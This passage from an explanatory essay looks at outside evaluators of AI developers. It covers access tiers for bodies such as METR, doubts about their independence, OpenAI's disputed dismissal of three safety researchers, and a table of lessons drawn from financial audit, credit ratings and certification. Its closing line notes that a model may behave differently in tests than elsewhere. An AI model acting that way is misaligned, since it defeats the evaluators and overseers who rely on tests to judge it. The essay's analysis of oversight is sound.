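Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises these arrangements and notes that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The article's criticism of the interviews is fair, because a developer that chooses the interviewees can keep an assessor away from someone who knows, for example, that a test was skipped. Approving staff is easier to defend if OpenAI only screens for security risks and conflicts of interest, as Transluce's terms allow. Transluce says its access is not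 comparable to an employee's.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is in the top tier, with near-employee access, but it cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic still chooses each evaluator's tier.

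Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does other business with Anthropic, so it is doubtful that it meets the second condition. Personal ties are harder to rule out. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one project had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Lilian Edwards, the law professor, calls giving auditors a desk among the people they audit "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Robin Bloomfield, the safety researcher, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies already. Disclosing those ties and moving people between assignments is more realistic than looking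 for experts who have none.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research's outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

The three say that OpenAI's reasons were a pretext. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company told him verbally, without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She told The Wall Street Journal that she had asked the company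 almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened the message by mistake and reported it immediately.

OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for violating clear policies on sensitive information, and that it does not fire people for raising concerns. In a statement quoted by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. It told reporters that the violations happened more than once and went beyond work with an outside evaluator. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company gave no further detail.

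The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Greenblatt had helped METR with the investigation and has since joined METR. OpenAI's security staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, a messaging app. OpenAI said it had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies passing any to the press.

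The public evidence does not show which account is right. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. The company did name METR as an assessor the following month, but for a narrower assessment than METR had proposed. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations. If he is right, assessors have a problem whether or not OpenAI had good reasons for the three dismissals, because assessors rely on employees to tell them when the documents are wrong.

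Finance has clearer rules than AI for dealing with outside assessors. American law forbids a listed company's directors and officers to mislead or coerce its auditor, and answering an auditor's questions is a normal part of an accountant's job. An AI researcher who talks to an assessor may have to guess which details would count as a leak. Korbak wants companies to write rules for such conversations, and METR has proposed private interviews with staff. A developer could adopt both and still protect its secrets, for example by listing the subjects employees may not discuss and letting them talk freely about everything else.

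### What carries over

| Borrowed from | What AI assessors can use | What they cannot assume |
|---|---|---|
| Financial audit | A check that is separate from the company's own statement; an overseer that inspects the assessors | A common unit for adding up failures; outside records like a bank's |
| Credit ratings | A public record of past ratings, which others compare with breaches and broken commitments | That a good grade predicts a low chance of disaster |
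| Product certification | Tests against a published standard, with a certificate that names the version and can lapse | That the product in use is the one the assessor tested |
| Nuclear peer review | Visits by experienced practitioners, who can speak frankly in private | That anyone who sees a confidential result will have a reason to act on it |
| Drug advisory committees | A public vote on one specific question, with reasons | That the developer needs anyone's permission to go ahead |

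Legislators could change some of the entries in the right-hand column by requiring permission before a release, making developers share the cost of accidents, or giving a public body the job of choosing assessors. But they cannot supply a common unit for measuring safety failures or a long record of catastrophes to test grades against, and they cannot guarantee that a model will behave in a test as it does elsewhere.
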